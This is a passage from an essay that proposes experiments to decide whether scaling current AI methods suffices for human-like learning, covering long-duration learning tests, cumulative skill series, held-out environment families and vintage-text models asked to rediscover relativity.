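A 40-hour test is affordable. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 for each ARC-AGI-3 game, and 40 hours is 300 times as long as eight minutes, so one attempt would cost roughly $100,000 at the same rate. Thirty people at $20 an hour would add $24,000. It is harder to find a task that rewards 40 hours of practice and that no developer has prepared for. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes revealing a game's rules only when play begins. Developers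 then couldn't prepare for that game, but they could still prepare for games of its type, and an agent that receives the rules doesn't have to discover them.

The comparison also depends on whether learning is measured per action or per hour. Ying and colleagues gave people and models the same amount of play, but the models took 15 to 20 times as long to compute their moves. An agent could therefore match people per action but lag far behind them per hour. Prior knowledge can also distort a learning curve, because an agent that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve.

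The most serious confounder is the length of the training trials. The Adaptive Agent kept improving for much longer once its training trials were longer. An agent may level off after five hours because its outer loop never rewarded anything that happened later. A plateau should therefore count against scale only if agents still level off after training on trials about as long as the test. If agents match people's rate of improvement through both the first and last ten hours of the test, that should weaken the case that ideas are missing.

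### Do skills build on one another?

The test of accumulation needs a long series, such as 200 tasks, in which later tasks depend on earlier ones and old tasks return without warning. At regular intervals, the tester gives a fresh copy of the agent the same task as the experienced agent. If the experienced agent needs 50 attempts and the fresh one needs 200, experience has reduced the practice needed by three quarters. The scale view predicts that this reduction will grow as the series gets longer.

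Researchers have tried only parts of this. The experiments on lasting learning used material such as database questions, facts and pictures, none of which required a series of skills that build on one another, like those leading from arithmetic to engineering.

Time is the main constraint. If each of 200 tasks takes a day, the series takes over six months, and adding computers doesn't shorten it because each task depends on the one before. The control copies also need computation, but they can run in parallel.

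An agent could appear to pass by saving finished solutions and looking them up, so the test should change each returning task enough that the old solution fails. An agent could also appear to fail because the tasks had too little in common for earlier ones to help anyone with later ones. Testing a group of people on part of the series would reveal this. If known methods produced savings that kept growing over hundreds of tasks while old skills survived, anyone who thinks lasting learning needs a new idea should change their mind. Supporters of scale should change theirs if the savings stopped growing after a few dozen tasks and neither a longer context nor further training of the weights helped.

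### What happens when a family of environments is missing?

An agent that has learned to learn should be able to learn a kind of task it never trained on, such as card games. To test this, a laboratory could train two copies of a model, identical except that only one trains on card games, and then give both some practice at new card games. The copy that never trained on them will probably start lower, even if it is a good learner. The useful measurements are how much practice it needs to catch up and whether that amount falls as the rest of the training becomes broader.

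A much more drastic approach is to remove everything written after a certain date from the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model with 13 billion weights on books, newspapers and patents from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design on web text. Among other tests, they had pairs of models like this write short programs in Python, a modern programming language. Each model saw some example programs and had 100 chances at each problem.

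The models trained on old text did far worse, but improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

Both sides can cite this result, because the ability largely disappeared without the relevant text, as the missing-ideas view predicts, but also improved with scale. The comparison is imperfect because computer-scanned old text contains many errors and covers different subjects. On tests of general knowledge, leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the twins. The models also had only a few examples to learn from, whereas a person from 1930 could have studied a manual and practised for months.

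Removing environments takes less computation than removing text, since a laboratory can keep the text-trained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning. But if card games are removed, the model may still have read about them or learned from the output of another model that played them. If large models could learn the missing families of environments with about as much practice as a person needs, that would be strong evidence for the scale view. If they still did poorly at each missing family after that much practice, however many others the training included, supporters of scale would have to explain why broad practice hadn't taught the models to learn.

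### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model could not have learned the answer from its training text, provided the text really stops at 1911.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy gives a reason to expect failure. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case; induction, which finds a rule from many cases; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He argues that Einstein's theory required abduction because Einstein had too little data for induction and couldn't deduce his starting assumptions. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor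 does with symptoms, but doesn't accept that they can invent a cause for which language has no template. As a remedy, he proposes a world model that can simulate physical situations.

Zahavy's argument shows that general relativity required an unusual kind of step, but not that prediction and reinforcement learning can't produce it. In the proposed test, a model with a 1911 cutoff could already have part of that step in its training data, because Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed box, in 1907. An earlier cutoff would test the claim better.

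The attempts so far have used small models. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, and even Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the observations.

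Such failures are almost no evidence about scale, because the models were trained with so little compute. Training talkie on its 260 billion tokens took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of text. That is some 50,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-1905*, with 3.3 billion weights and 40 billion tokens, took about $8 \times 10^{20}$. These projects are cheap, and in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) built a much smaller model for about $80. But the supply of old text is limited, however much money developers have. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. To go much further, developers would have to add synthetic tasks and keep modern physics out of them.

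Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is already difficult. Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws, and 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s. A single misdated physics textbook in the training data could invalidate the test.

Judges who know the answer can also be too generous. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that even this frontier contains both discoveries and hallucinations. A model that writes 10,000 theories may include the right one by luck. The test should therefore require the model to choose one theory, derive its predictions and identify which observation would refute it.

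Even at full scale, a system's failure to discover general relativity would be weak evidence that it lacks human-level generality. Almost nobody could have discovered it, and people who couldn't are still general learners. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) compares this to chess, where perhaps half a dozen people could have beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997.

We would learn more from a graded test than from a single pass or fail. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI examples of the first two but puts a question mark under the third, which includes general relativity. Researchers could test models of several sizes on a range of later discoveries from all three groups and see whether larger models get further, from solutions to equations to frameworks.

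Some alternatives don't use old text. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a recent discovery they shouldn't know yet, and Epoch AI's invention test did roughly this. This approach works with the largest models, but only until the next ones train on the discovery. Tests set in invented worlds stay useful longer, because a program can change the laws of nature for each test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses such worlds. It splits scientific reasoning into four steps and tests each separately, so a failure shows which step went wrong.

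In one such experiment in July 2026, which 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. It clearly failed to find a shared explanation, but it was a specialised model of orbits. Researchers would learn more by letting a leading model run its own experiments in worlds with unfamiliar laws, and repeating the test as models grow.

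If a model with a clean early cutoff chose and defended the right theory in a handful of tries, Zahavy and others who think language models can't make such leaps should abandon that claim. The result would be little evidence of lasting learning, which the model might still lack. Supporters of scale should be troubled if the largest models kept finding a separate formula for every invented world, with no improvement between generations, while people given the same experiments found the common law. Failures of models the size of talkie needn't worry them.
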